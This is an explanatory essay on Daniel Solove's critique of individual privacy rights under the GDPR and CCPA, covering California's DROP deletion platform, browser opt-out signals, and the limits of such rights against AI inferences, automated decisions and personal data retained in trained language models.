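# Daniel Solove's "The Limitations of Privacy Rights" and individual rights against AI data processing

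## Privacy rights in law and what Solove claims about them

A privacy right is a person's legal power over data about them. It may let them see the file a company keeps on them, correct errors in it, have it deleted, or stop the company from selling it. Constitutional rights in the United States mostly restrain government, but privacy rights in statutes can also bind private companies. These statutory rights usually have no effect until the person invokes them. Legislators in Europe, Latin America and the United States have built much of privacy law on such rights. This approach, called here the individual control model, lets each person decide what happens to their data and gives them the legal means to do so.

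In *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, criticized privacy law's reliance on individual rights. He argues that rights belong in privacy law but cannot be its main protection. He dated a draft February 2022, and the *Notre Dame Law Review* published the article in March 2023.

### How rights became central

The US Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970, giving people rights to see and correct the files that credit bureaus held on them. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare reported on the spread of computer records, which it feared would leave individuals powerless. The committee proposed Fair Information Practice Principles, under which people should be able to know what data an organization collects and why, correct errors in it, and prevent new uses of it. Britain's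 Younger Committee had drawn up ten principles a year earlier, many of them similar. Solove points out that it phrased none of them as individual rights, and the American committee could have done the same.

The principles also became narrower as legislators wrote them into law. Cate (2006) writes in *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles* that the early principles combined limits on organizations, such as rules on data quality and permitted uses, with procedures such as consent and access. National laws of the 1990s and 2000s increasingly reduced them to notice, choice, access, security and enforcement. Some of the measures Solove asks for are therefore older than the model he criticizes.

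Latin American countries put privacy rights into their constitutions. Brazil was first, in 1988, with the writ of habeas data ("you have the data"), and Paraguay, Peru, Argentina, Ecuador and Colombia followed by 1997. Lawyers in the region now speak of the ARCO rights: access, rectification, cancellation and opposition. The European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive had a longer list, with rights to information, access, rectification, restriction, erasure and objection, and a right not to be subject to automated decisions. In 2016 the EU replaced the directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which kept all seven and added data portability.

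California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in 2018. Virginia and Colorado passed their own laws in 2021. By June 2026, 24 states had comprehensive privacy laws, including four (Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont) added that year, according to Salow's *U.S. State Privacy Law Landscape Expands to 24 States* (2026). Congress had still not passed a comprehensive federal statute. A Republican-backed bill, the SECURE Data Act, would replace the state laws with a single national standard. Critics told Congress it would weaken the stronger state laws, as the news agency IANS reported in *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026).

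The state laws are very similar. Solove surveyed them in *U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), a guide for TeachPrivacy, the training company he founded. Nearly all grant rights to know, access, correct, delete and port data, and most let people opt out of targeted advertising, profiling and the sale of their data.

Solove calls rights the "clear center of gravity" of these laws and cites enforcement examples published by California's attorney general. Most concerned defective privacy notices, missing opt-out links and unanswered requests. This evidence calls for some caution because, as he points out, regulators hear of many violations through complaints, and a consumer notices a missing link far more easily than a hidden misuse of data. His point is that the statutes emphasize rights, though most also require reasonable security, and most require a privacy impact assessment for some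 kinds of processing. Waldman (2022), in *Privacy's Rights Trap*, likewise describes individual rights as the backbone of every privacy bill introduced in the United States in the preceding several years.

### The rights in the GDPR and the CCPA

The GDPR sets out its rights in Chapter III, *Rights of the data subject*. The table describes each right in plain terms beside its nearest Californian counterpart, drawing mainly on the California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*.

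| GDPR right | What it allows a person to do | Does the CCPA grant it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information (articles 13 and 14) | Learn who is processing their data, for what purpose and who will receive it | Yes |
| Access (article 15) | Find out whether an organization is processing data about them, and get a copy | Yes, free of charge up to twice a year |
| Rectification (article 16) | Have wrong data corrected and incomplete data completed | Yes, for wrong data, since January 2023 |
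| Erasure (article 17) | Have data deleted on certain grounds, for instance when the organization no longer needs it | Yes, for data the business collected from the person, with exceptions |
| Restriction (article 18) | Have an organization keep data but stop using it, for instance while it checks a disputed fact | Only in part: people can limit the use and disclosure of sensitive data |
| Portability (article 20) | Receive data they provided in a machine-readable format and take it to another organization | Yes |
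| Objection (article 21) | Demand that an organization stop certain processing, unless it shows compelling grounds to continue | Only in part: people can opt out of the sale of data and its sharing for targeted advertising |
| Automated decisions (article 22) | Not be subject to a decision made solely by software that has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions | Only in part, through regulations |

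Article 19 supports the other duties. An organization that corrects, erases or restricts data must inform everyone to whom it has disclosed that data of the change, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

In July 2025, California adopted regulations that implement rights to access information about a business's use of automated decisionmaking technology and to opt out of that use, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The CCPA also forbids businesses to discriminate against people who use their rights and makes any contract term that waives those rights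 unenforceable.

Rights with the same name can differ in scope. A European who wants data erased must fit one of the grounds in article 17 of the GDPR, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. A Californian needs no ground, but can demand deletion only of data that the business collected from them. Virginia's deletion right also covers data that a business obtained about the person from other sources.

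Erasure is also easy to confuse with the "right to be forgotten", partly because the title of the GDPR's article 17 includes that phrase in brackets. Erasure destroys data, while the right to be forgotten only removes search results that lead to it. The latter right comes from a 2014 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *Google Spain v. AEPD*. A Spanish man had found that a Google search for his name led to newspaper pages about his old debts. The court required Google to remove certain results from searches for his name, but the newspaper could keep its pages online. Solove prefers to call this a right to obscurity, because the information still exists but is harder to find.

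The judges derived this right from the 1995 directive, and article 17 does not spell it out. The article does require an organization that has published data and must erase it to take reasonable steps to tell others processing the data that the person wants links and copies erased too. This duty falls on the publisher and does not settle when a search engine must remove a result for someone's name. In the United States, Solove expects the First Amendment to block many uses of a right to be forgotten, because such a right would restrict newsworthy information or material from court records. The CCPA's deletion right would be a poor substitute, since the law's definition of personal information excludes much that is publicly available.

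### Notice and choice, and privacy self-management

European and American law start from different defaults. Under the GDPR, an organization needs a legal basis to process personal data, which can be consent or the organization's own "legitimate interests." American law generally lets companies use data as they like if they cause no recognized harm, and it regulates much of that use through notice and choice. The company publishes a privacy notice describing what data it collects and how it uses it, and people can opt out of the uses that the law or the company lets them refuse. If they do nothing, the law often treats them as having agreed.

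In a report to Congress, quoted in a post on the Open Legal Blog Archive (2018), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, called notice the "most fundamental principle" and consumer choice or consent the second widely accepted one. The FTC also gives privacy notices some legal force by treating a broken promise in one as a deceptive trade practice. A company therefore has to keep to any limits it writes down, but this restricts it very little if its notice contains almost none.

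An opt-out system allows a company to process personal data until the person objects, while an opt-in system requires the company to wait for an affirmative act, such as ticking a box. The GDPR does not accept inaction as consent. American statutes use both methods. The federal law on children's online privacy is opt-in, while the laws on financial privacy and commercial email rely heavily on opt-outs. Under the CCPA, a business may sell an adult's data until the adult objects, but it needs permission to sell the data of anyone it knows to be under 16. For children under 13, a parent or guardian must give that permission. Solove thinks opt-in is better because it does not rely on the fiction that silence is consent, but he doubts that it fixes much, since a website can get nearly everyone to click without understanding what they have accepted.

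Whether silence or a click counts as consent matters because consent changes what a company may lawfully do. Solove (2023), in *Murky Consent*, borrows the legal scholar Heidi Hurd's phrase "moral magic" to describe how consent makes an otherwise wrong or illegal act legitimate.

Ten years earlier, Solove (2013) had named the wider problem in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, a short article in the *Harvard Law Review*. The article introduced the term "privacy self-management" for the approach in which the law gives people a set of rights and leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits of each collection, use or disclosure of their data. He wrote that such a system "attempts to be neutral about substance", in a passage reproduced in the blog post *The Problems with Managing Privacy by Asking and Giving Consent* (2013). Legislators need only ask whether the person agreed to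 a given use of data, without deciding whether that use is good or bad.

The dilemma in the title of Solove's 2013 article is that if consent is often not meaningful, the state could forbid certain uses of data outright, but that would deny people the choice even more directly. Solove called self-management a necessary part of any privacy regime that was "being asked to do work beyond its capabilities". In the 2023 article he makes almost the same complaint, but extends it from mainly consent to all the rights in the GDPR's list, including access, correction and erasure, which people use after an organization already has their data.

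### The thesis and its limits

Solove bases his thesis on two meanings of "control" that he thinks policymakers confuse. The first is individuals' control over their own data, and the second is the data industry being under control, meaning that enforceable limits apply to the collection, processing and transfer of data across the whole industry. Someone who persuades a company to delete their record has exercised individual control, but the company may still be collecting data about everyone else, limited only by its own privacy notice. In Solove's view, privacy rights were never designed to bring the data industry under control, and they also fail to give individuals control.

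Solove compared privacy protection to milk safety in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Daniel Solove on Privacy, Technology, and the Rule of Law*. People buy milk without researching the farm or becoming experts on pasteurization because the law ensures that it is reasonably safe. They still choose by price and brand. On this analogy, privacy law leaves people to work out for themselves whether the use of their data is safe.

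Solove gives three reasons why rights cannot be the main protection for privacy: people have too little time to use them against so many organizations, they know too little to make the decisions well, and one person's data affects others. He would instead rely mostly on structural duties, which apply to an organization whether or not anyone makes a request. For example, a right to correct a record would back up a duty to keep accurate records.

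Solove's claim that rights "fail" at individual control is stronger than some of what he says elsewhere in the article, where he grants that rights give people "a small amount of power" and that individual control is achievable "in a limited way". The two positions are consistent if he is judging rights by the standard that supporters of these laws set. He quotes the Californian campaign's aim of "putting consumers back in charge of their own data". A person who gets one credit report corrected has benefited, but is not in charge of their data. Rights often succeed by a more modest standard, as a way to settle a particular matter with a particular organization, and Solove's argument does not depend on denying this.

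Solove writes that rights "should certainly be part of privacy laws", but that these laws must "augment" them with broader measures. He objects to using rights as the primary means of regulation and to blaming people who do not exercise them. When California's privacy agency ran a newspaper advertisement in 2024 telling residents "the ball is in your court", Solove praised the effort to educate but objected to the message, because it gives people a task they are ill-equipped to do and then invites others to blame them for not doing it. To answer him, a defender of the individual control model would have to show not just that some people benefit from their rights, but that rights, used about as often as people really use them, change how organizations treat everyone's data.

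Solove accepts that privacy rights have some benefits. To answer an access request, a company has to find out what data it holds and how it uses them, which he says can improve its practices generally. Writing a privacy notice can have a similar effect, and he cites the law professor Peter Swire's observation that notices led organizations to "inspect their own practices". A published notice also gives regulators, advocates and outside experts something to check the company against, even if hardly any customers read it. He also values the right to correction as a fallback for the occasional error that a person discovers and cares enough to fix.

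The gains inside organizations are the most important of these concessions because they benefit people who never make a request, but they are also the least certain. Solove acknowledges that not every organization takes the opportunity to organize its data, and in a footnote he cites Waldman's *Industry Unbound* (2021), which criticizes internal compliance programs as ineffective.

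## Why rights exercised one person at a time do not scale

Solove's three reasons are independent, so each needs its own test, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. If software sent all of a person's requests, they would no longer lack time but would still need to know which requests were worth sending. Someone with both the time and the knowledge would still have no control over what companies infer about them from other people's data.

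### The workload

Solove describes rights as "an endless burden of chores". A request usually affects only the organization that receives it, while hundreds or even thousands hold data about the same person. The data also keep changing, as when a credit bureau constantly adds to its files, so a careful person might have to check their own file every day. He concludes that nobody can use their rights systematically enough to control what organizations do with data about them.

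Just reading privacy notices takes too long. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that reading every relevant notice would take a person more than 200 hours a year, a figure Solove cites. Acting on them takes even more time. Suppose 500 organizations hold data about someone, who sends each of them four requests a year, for access, correction, deletion and an opt-out. If each request takes ten minutes, including finding the form and proving identity, the total is 500 × 4 × 10 = 20,000 minutes, which is about 333 hours, or more than eight 40-hour weeks.

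These inputs are assumptions, and the total rises or falls in proportion to each. A person who only wants deletion needs 83 hours. But 500 organizations is not an extravagant guess, since more than 650 data brokers alone had registered in California by October 2026, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). (CalPrivacy is the short name of the California Privacy Protection Agency.)

Nobody has the hours to use every right everywhere, but a few people's requests could in principle still restrain a company by changing how it treats everyone. Solove answers this by comparing privacy rights with constitutional ones. Someone who wins a First Amendment challenge to a law may get it struck down for the whole country, whereas someone who has a record deleted has usually changed one record. There are exceptions, such as the CCPA's requirement that a business pass a deletion request on to third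 parties that have the data, but even then the request concerns only one person.

### Use and compliance

Solove reported in 2023 that Google received about 800,000 requests to remove search results in the year after the *Google Spain* judgment, and later about 500,000 a year. Google granted roughly half. Solove considers the number of requests low for the EU's population. With some 450 million people, the later rate is about one request a year for every 900. The comparison is weaker than it looks because most people probably have no search result they want removed, and the figures do not show how many of those who do want one removed ever ask.

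Medical records are a better test of compliance, because patients know who holds their records, often need them, and have a strong right to a copy under HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy. In one study that Solove cites, more than half of providers did not meet the law's basic requirements for supplying records, and a further 20 percent supplied them only after the request went to a supervisor. Another study found that only 33 percent of hospitals offered email on their request forms, although patients are entitled to receive records that way. Given these failures, ten minutes may be too low an estimate of the time each request takes.

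More recent evidence from California concerns companies that make privacy requests unnecessarily hard. In *Reducing Friction in the Exercise of Privacy Rights*, CalPrivacy staff members Anderson and McCulloh (2026) list settlements with Honda, Ford and the clothing company Todd Snyder over how they verified people's identity. Honda and Todd Snyder had also asked for more personal information than necessary. Anderson and McCulloh want rules that expressly forbid companies from hiding opt-out forms from search engines, leaving broken links unrepaired, or making people complete several CAPTCHAs or duplicate forms.

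*California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026) says reporters found 35 data brokers whose deletion pages contained code that hid the pages from Google's results. Settlements and press investigations show that some companies, including large ones, obstruct privacy requests, but not how common this is.

### One request to many organizations

Rules against obstruction make each request quicker. A more serious objection to the workload argument is that a single request can replace many. California has tried this with a state deletion platform and with browser signals.

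Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here* explains that the CCPA's deletion right was of little use against data brokers because people have no dealings with them and rarely know which ones hold their data. The Delete Act of 2023 required CalPrivacy to build the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened to the public in January 2026. Brokers had to start processing requests on August 1.

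A user first proves that they live in California, then enters identifiers such as their name, email address and phone number. They can add their phone's advertising ID or their car's identification number to improve the chance of a match. DROP hashes the identifiers, which turns them into scrambled codes. Each broker hashes its own records the same way and compares the codes, so it learns whose data to delete only when two codes match.

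Brokers must check the platform for deletion requests at least once every 45 days, according to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*. If a broker later acquires data about the same person, it must delete that data in the next cycle, and the Delete Act bars it from selling or sharing new data about them. These rules address Solove's point that requests go out of date. At ten minutes each, 650 separate deletion requests would take about 108 hours. The whole DROP process takes less than ten minutes, according to CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026).

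DROP attracted over 242,000 people in its first eight weeks, far more than the agency had forecast (PPC Land, *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks*). By November 24 it had more than 600,000 users (Smalley, 2026, *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*). These sign-ups suggest that effort had been deterring people, but the users are still only about 1.5 percent of California's roughly 39 million residents.

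Compliance looks good so far, according to the brokers' own reports. By early October, 99 percent of users had deletions reported by at least one broker, and 70 percent by 100 or more. By late November, the average was over 200 reported deletions per user. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a blog series from the app company Sirveil, points out that these counts come from status codes that brokers enter themselves. A broker can also accurately report a record as deleted while keeping data the law exempts, data it collected directly from the person, and backup copies it has not restored or used.

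Outside checks are still at an early stage. In June 2026, two journalists recruited readers to test whether brokers obey the requests (The Markup, *Californians can protect their personal data with one click*, 2026). Brokers must be audited every three years from January 2028, and in November 2026 CalPrivacy proposed rules that would require them to hire outside auditors (Appel, *California privacy agency proposes independent audits for data brokers*, 2026).

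The penalties may matter more than the time saved. A broker that fails to process deletion requests faces a fine of $200 per day for each consumer, according to Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*. A broker that ignored all 600,000 users could in theory owe $120 million for a single day. Acting individually, those people could hardly have put that much pressure on a company they had never heard of.

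Known fines are far smaller and have mostly concerned registration, which matters because DROP reaches only registered brokers. One Virginia company agreed to honor DROP requests and pay $36,400 for registering late, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. An Iowa broker settled claims that it had failed to register and had demanded unnecessary information from people opting out. Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker* describes the case as the agency's first privacy action against a broker. CalPrivacy warned in *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) that it has also found brokers filing incorrect registrations, and it can fine them $200 for each day the errors stay in the registry.

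A browser opt-out signal covers websites instead of brokers. The best-known signal is Global Privacy Control, a setting that makes a browser send a short message with its requests for web pages. A business that sells personal data or shares it for targeted advertising must treat the message as a valid opt-out. CalPrivacy's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) applies the opt-out to the browser or device and to any profile the business links to that browser or device, even one without a name. If the business knows who the person is, the opt-out covers the person too. The business must not require more information before complying.

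Some companies have ignored the signals, and CalPrivacy reached settlements over this with the retailer Tractor Supply in 2025 and with PlayOn Sports in 2026. Under the Opt Me Out Act, browser developers must offer the setting from January 1, 2027. On December 4, 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) began formal rulemaking on the signals. The proposed rules would name Global Privacy Control and require businesses to honor a signal before loading the trackers they use to sell or share data.

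Solove's first argument no longer holds in California as he stated it for data brokers and the online sale of data, but it still holds for much else. DROP does not send access or correction requests, and it does not cover the shops, employers and social networks that people deal with directly. A browser signal stops a website from selling data but not from using it for its own purposes.

Californians still have to send ordinary deletion requests to these companies one at a time. Starting January 1, 2027, a law signed in September 2026 will extend those requests to data a business obtained from someone else and require online-only businesses to accept requests online, such as through a web form (CalPrivacy, *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights*, 2026).

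DROP also supports part of Solove's argument. It works because the state runs a registry, requires every broker to check the platform and fines those that don't. These are structural duties, although brokers only have to delete the data of people who have signed up.

### What people cannot know

Solove argues that people would make bad choices about their data however long they spent on them, because they cannot tell which choice is good for them. The benefits of disclosing data, such as a free service or a convenient app, are immediate and easy to see. But the risks depend on what organizations later do with the data and what other data they combine it with, which even experts cannot foresee.

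Solove gives the example of a photo, which once revealed only what was in the picture. A digital photo can also record when and where someone took it, and software has become much better at identifying the people and objects in it. Someone who posted a picture years ago could not have taken today's software into account. Solove also cites a documentary about amateur investigators who identified a man from videos he had posted of himself killing kittens. They started with objects visible in the videos and eventually worked out where he lived using Google Maps and the backgrounds of his photos.

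People also do not know who holds their data. Life and health insurers in the United States consult files kept by the Medical Information Bureau. Anyone can ask to see their own file, but many people have never heard of the bureau. Sergio Ramirez did not know that his credit report wrongly flagged him as a possible terrorist until he tried to buy a car and the salesperson told him.

This argument is strongest for consent to new uses of data, where a person has to predict consequences. It is much weaker for correction. Someone whose credit report lists a debt they have already paid can tell that the entry should be removed without predicting anything. Deleting a broker's file is also a fairly easy decision, since most people get no obvious benefit from the broker having it. Solove's statement that people could not use rights meaningfully even with enough time is therefore too broad.

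California's voters accepted much of Solove's premise but drew a different conclusion. Proposition 24, the 2020 ballot measure that strengthened the CCPA, stated that most consumers "never have the time to read or understand" companies' terms. Its rationale was that people who could simply tell a business not to sell their data would not need to search its privacy policy to find out whether it does. *Notices & Disclosures* (Zhao and Shaikh, 2026) quotes both passages.

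A blanket refusal reduces what a person needs to know, and DROP reduces it further because its users do not need to know which brokers exist. That is enough for people who want none of their data sold. It helps much less when people want to allow some uses and refuse others, such as letting an app use location data for directions but not for setting prices, because they still have to predict what the company will do.

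### Other people's data

Solove's third argument is that data about one person often describes other people or allows conclusions about them, but a privacy right covers only the data of the person who exercises it. Individual choices therefore cannot give each person control over information about them, even if everyone knows everything about their own data and chooses well.

Shared data is about two or more people. Everyone in a group photo has an interest in it, and a person who sends their DNA to a testing company also discloses facts about their relatives. Solove imagines selling a copy of his book to a celebrity and announcing it online. The sale is part of both their lives, so a right that treats the fact as belonging to one of them cannot settle whether he may talk about it. Data portability raises the same problem. Someone who moves their LinkedIn contacts to another service also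 moves other people's email addresses, but an export without them is much less useful.

Interrelated data is data about one person that changes what others can infer about someone else. Solove illustrates it with the board game Clue, in which players identify a murderer by eliminating suspects. Suppose a company keeps a record on each of the six characters, marking Colonel Mustard as guilty and the other five as innocent. If Mustard has his record deleted, anyone who knows that there were six suspects and one killer can still identify him from the five remaining records.

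To protect Mustard, the company would have to change the other records too. If it changed Professor Plum's from "innocent" back to "suspect", and the two men had seemed equally likely to be the killer at the start, a reader would put the chance that Mustard did it at one in two. If it changed all five of the other records, the chance would fall to one in six. But the company would then be listing five people as suspects when it knew they were innocent, and they could reasonably object that their records were now wrong.

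Solove's game example shows that deletion can fail completely, but not that it usually does. Mustard's guilt can be deduced with certainty because the list of suspects is complete and exactly one of them did it. Companies mostly estimate probabilities by finding patterns in many people's data and applying them to someone who appears similar. They normally need a few facts about that person, such as an age or a postcode, and deleting those facts can make a prediction worse or impossible.

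Solove credits the idea that data is relational to Salomé Viljoen, a legal scholar who argues that data is valuable to companies largely because it shows "the ways that people are like one another". He takes the phrase "inference economy" from another legal scholar, Alicia Solow-Niederman, and uses it for businesses built on predictions from these similarities.

DROP and browser signals do little about this. They remove or restrict data about the people who use them, but brokers can keep collecting data about the other 98 percent of Californians and looking for patterns in it. A company that still has a few facts about a DROP user can apply those patterns to that person. If nearly everyone signed up, brokers would have far less data, but a legislature could achieve this more directly by requiring deletion without a request.

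## What individual rights can and cannot do about AI systems

Legislators designed privacy rights for records, which a person can read, dispute or have deleted. AI systems also draw inferences from records and use those inferences in decisions. Training turns records into a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A right that works well for records may do little about an inference, a decision or a trained model.

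### Inferences

In 2012 the journalist Charles Duhigg reported in the *New York Times* that the retailer Target had built an algorithm to identify pregnant customers from their shopping before they started buying baby products. Purchases that suggested pregnancy included unscented lotion, scent-free soap, cotton balls and vitamins. One father complained about the baby advertisements his family was getting, then learned that his teenage daughter was pregnant.

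Solove returns to the Target story in his October essay, *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026). Target's customers knew that the shop could see what they bought, but not that it was working out who was pregnant. A privacy notice describes the data a company collects, but the company makes its inferences afterwards. Solove concludes that consent becomes "a farce" under both opt-in and opt-out laws. Longer notices would help only partly, because AI finds unexpected patterns and a company cannot disclose an inference it has not yet thought of. Target, however, set out to find pregnant customers and could have disclosed this, so the argument is strongest for unplanned inferences.

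Inference also undermines the special rules for sensitive data. Many privacy laws set stricter conditions for categories such as health and religion. A purchase of cotton balls is not health data, but a company may use it to help infer a pregnancy, which is. Solove thinks privacy laws have a problem whether or not they recognize inferences. If a law protects only the sensitive facts that people hand over, a company can avoid it by inferring them. If the law also protects any data from which someone could infer a sensitive fact, almost all data becomes sensitive, even a shopping list.

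Solove cites a review of 327 inference studies that lists many attributes that can be inferred, including health, religion, income, political views and sexual orientation. In studies of Facebook likes, researchers inferred people's race with 95 percent accuracy, their political party with 85 percent and drug use with 65 percent. These results come from particular datasets and don't show how accurate companies' inferences usually are. At 65 percent accuracy, many people will get the wrong label. Solove points out in his 2025 article *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* that wrong inferences lead to misguided decisions, while correct ones expose private facts.

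People's other rights give them little control over inferences about them. Companies that answer access requests often send the data they used without explaining how they analyzed it or what they concluded. The GDPR's portability right covers only data that the person provided, directly or through their activity. To have data corrected, a person must show that it is false, and they cannot yet disprove a prediction that they will miss a loan payment next year.

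Solove wants the law to treat inferred data like collected data. The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt have proposed a "right to reasonable inferences", under which an organization would have to justify high-risk inferences before making them. Solove welcomes the idea but considers it far from enough. Although Wachter and Mittelstadt call it a right, much of its value would come from the structural duty it places on organizations to provide that justification in advance.

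### Automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organization relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Other articles require organizations to disclose that they make such decisions, provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences.

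The consent exception in article 22 again lets people click to accept terms they do not understand. The word "solely" is also a problem, because even a small amount of human involvement can take a decision outside the article. Solove accepts that the drafters needed some limit, since the article might otherwise cover every decision in which somebody looked at a statistic. He suggests covering decisions in which automation plays a "material role".

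In *SCHUFA* (2023) and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), both decided after Solove's 2023 article, the EU's Court of Justice widened people's rights over automated decisions. This partly answers his complaint that the rights are too narrow. His remaining objections concern what a person can achieve by using them.

The GDPR regulates automated decisions, but Solove argues that the law should regulate inference "much more than automation". Suppose a bank's software rejects everyone whose income is below a published threshold. That decision is fully automated, but it is easy to understand and check. If a loan officer at another bank rejects an applicant because a score predicts that they will default, a human is in charge, but the decision depends on a guess that the applicant cannot examine.

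Having a person review an automated decision may not improve it either. The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban warn of "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's answer too much. If a reviewer approves nearly everything the software recommends, the review delays decisions and provides little protection.

Solove also doubts that explanations can do what the law expects of them. A machine-learning system finds patterns in many people's data, so he argues that fully explaining one person's result would require everyone else's data too, which the company cannot disclose without invading those people's privacy. He is right about full explanations, but people often need much less. An applicant who learns that a lender counted an old debt against them can show that they paid it, without seeing anyone else's file. But a single applicant cannot find out whether the lender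 gives debts too much weight, because that requires comparing the outcomes of many borrowers. Solove notes that companies can disclose details about their training data without releasing it, and that researchers can vet algorithms.

A right to correct personal data does not protect people from a bad formula applied to accurate data. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people fix errors in their credit files, but Solove points out that it gives them no say in how their scores are calculated. When Amazon tried to build a hiring algorithm for technical jobs, it trained the system on ten years of its own hiring data, which favored men, and the system favored men too. A right to correct her file would not have helped a rejected woman, because the data could have been accurate in every detail.

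In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and Urban defend individual rights on different grounds. They observe that American proposals on algorithms have mostly focused on reducing risk across whole systems and ignored individual due process, whereas the GDPR provides for both. They concede that the GDPR's right to contest is still mostly a general standard, with few rules on what a company must do when someone objects.

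Solove agrees that people need a way to be heard and to have complaints decided, but he would not rely on this for most of the law's protection. His own criticisms of AI make the right to contest more valuable than that position suggests. He argues that automated systems discard whatever they cannot easily quantify, including the unusual facts of a person's life. The person affected can supply those facts, which an outside check of average results may miss.

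Solove also cites data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who points out that organizations often collect no data on the people an algorithm misjudges. A lender never sees whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. Successful challenges could provide some of this evidence, but only if the company uses them to check its formula instead of just reversing individual decisions. Even then, the evidence will be incomplete, because people who do not suspect an error will not complain.

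American law is only beginning to offer comparable rights. Solove wrote in 2023 that the CCPA lets people opt out of automated decisions and learn about the logic behind them and their likely outcome. This overstated the statute, because the provision he cites for the same claim in 2025 directs the attorney general to issue regulations and did not by itself give consumers a working right.

The rights to get information and to opt out were introduced only in California's regulations of July 2025, and businesses have until January 2027 to comply. The same regulations require businesses to carry out risk assessments, whether or not a consumer requests them.

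### Data inside trained models

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to improve its output on the training data. Deleting a record from the dataset afterwards does not change those parameters. The legal scholar Tiffany Li calls the lasting imprint of the data an "algorithmic shadow". As Solove explains, a company that collected data illegally can delete it as ordered and still benefit from the model trained on it.

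Regulators disagree on whether the right to erasure covers AI models. The data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark hold that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, store statistical relationships between pieces of text, not personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said in 2024 that models trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous. Developers must assess whether someone could extract personal data by means reasonably likely to be used. Staufer describes both positions in *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025).

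The FTC avoided this question in 2021 when it ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete improperly collected data and "any models or algorithms" it had developed with that data. Everalbum had used customers' photos and videos for facial recognition without their consent. Deleting the models removes the algorithmic shadow for everyone in the dataset, including people who never made a request.

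Solove doubts that any regulator would do the same to a company like OpenAI, whose most popular models are worth billions of dollars. He also thinks deleting a whole model over one person's data would be excessive, but that the remedy could suit a model built mostly on improperly gathered data or one that causes considerable harm. Li worries that the remedy could ruin small startups. It may therefore hurt small companies most and be least likely to reach large ones, even though a large company's model may contain data about far more people.

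A less drastic approach is to remove only one person's data from the model, but this requires first finding out what the model holds about them. A person asking Google to remove a search result can give the page's address, but a language model has no list of entries to point to. Staufer therefore built WikiMem, a set of more than 5,000 sentence templates for testing which facts a model associates with a person.

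Staufer tested 15 language models on 200 people with entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Half of the people were prominent online. For each person's occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship, Staufer compared the probability each model assigned to the true answer and to 100 false ones, using 11 different wordings. The score was how much more likely an answer became when the person's name replaced a phrase like "this person", minus the average effect of similar-looking names. Subtracting that average reduces the credit a model gets for guessing a nationality from the sound of a name.

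An 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 38.8 percent for the well-known people and 22.4 percent for the others on a strict measure that rewarded consistency across wordings. When one successful wording was enough, its score for the well-known people rose above 80 percent for every type of fact. The choice of measure matters legally because a fact that the model reveals under only one wording may still be accessible by reasonably likely means. Larger models did not always hold more facts, but they tended to favor the right answers by a wider margin.

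Staufer's method is not yet a practical way to answer an access request. The tester needs to know the true facts in advance, so the method can confirm that a model holds someone's birthplace but cannot list everything the model might reveal about them. Even the lesser-known people in the study had Wikidata entries, which most people do not have.

Once someone has identified the data, machine unlearning is supposed to remove its influence without retraining the model from scratch. The strictest standard, exact unlearning, requires the resulting model to be statistically identical to one trained without the data. Meeting this standard usually requires retraining, which is too expensive to repeat for every request. Most methods instead adjust the existing model to weaken its performance on the unwanted data while preserving its performance on the rest.

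Researchers do not yet have a reliable way to tell whether unlearning works. Many studies report that it is shallow, because testers could recover the supposedly forgotten information by training the model a little further or by searching for a suitable prompt. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that such tests can themselves put the information into the model. Results also changed with question format. The tests can therefore make unlearning look worse or better than it is.

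In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to August 2026, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) distinguish between deleting a record, blocking an answer and removing the data's influence, and say that each needs its own evidence. A chatbot's refusal to discuss someone does not show that the model has lost the information. Many chatbots also search document collections and keep memories of past conversations, so a fact removed from the model can survive there. A chatbot can therefore still reveal what a record contained after the company has truthfully reported deleting it.

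False statements by AI systems can also be hard to correct. ChatGPT once invented a sexual harassment scandal and named a real law professor as the culprit. A credit bureau can correct a wrong entry, but there may be no false record behind an invented accusation. In a 2024 complaint, the privacy group noyb said that ChatGPT gives false information about people and that OpenAI cannot correct it.

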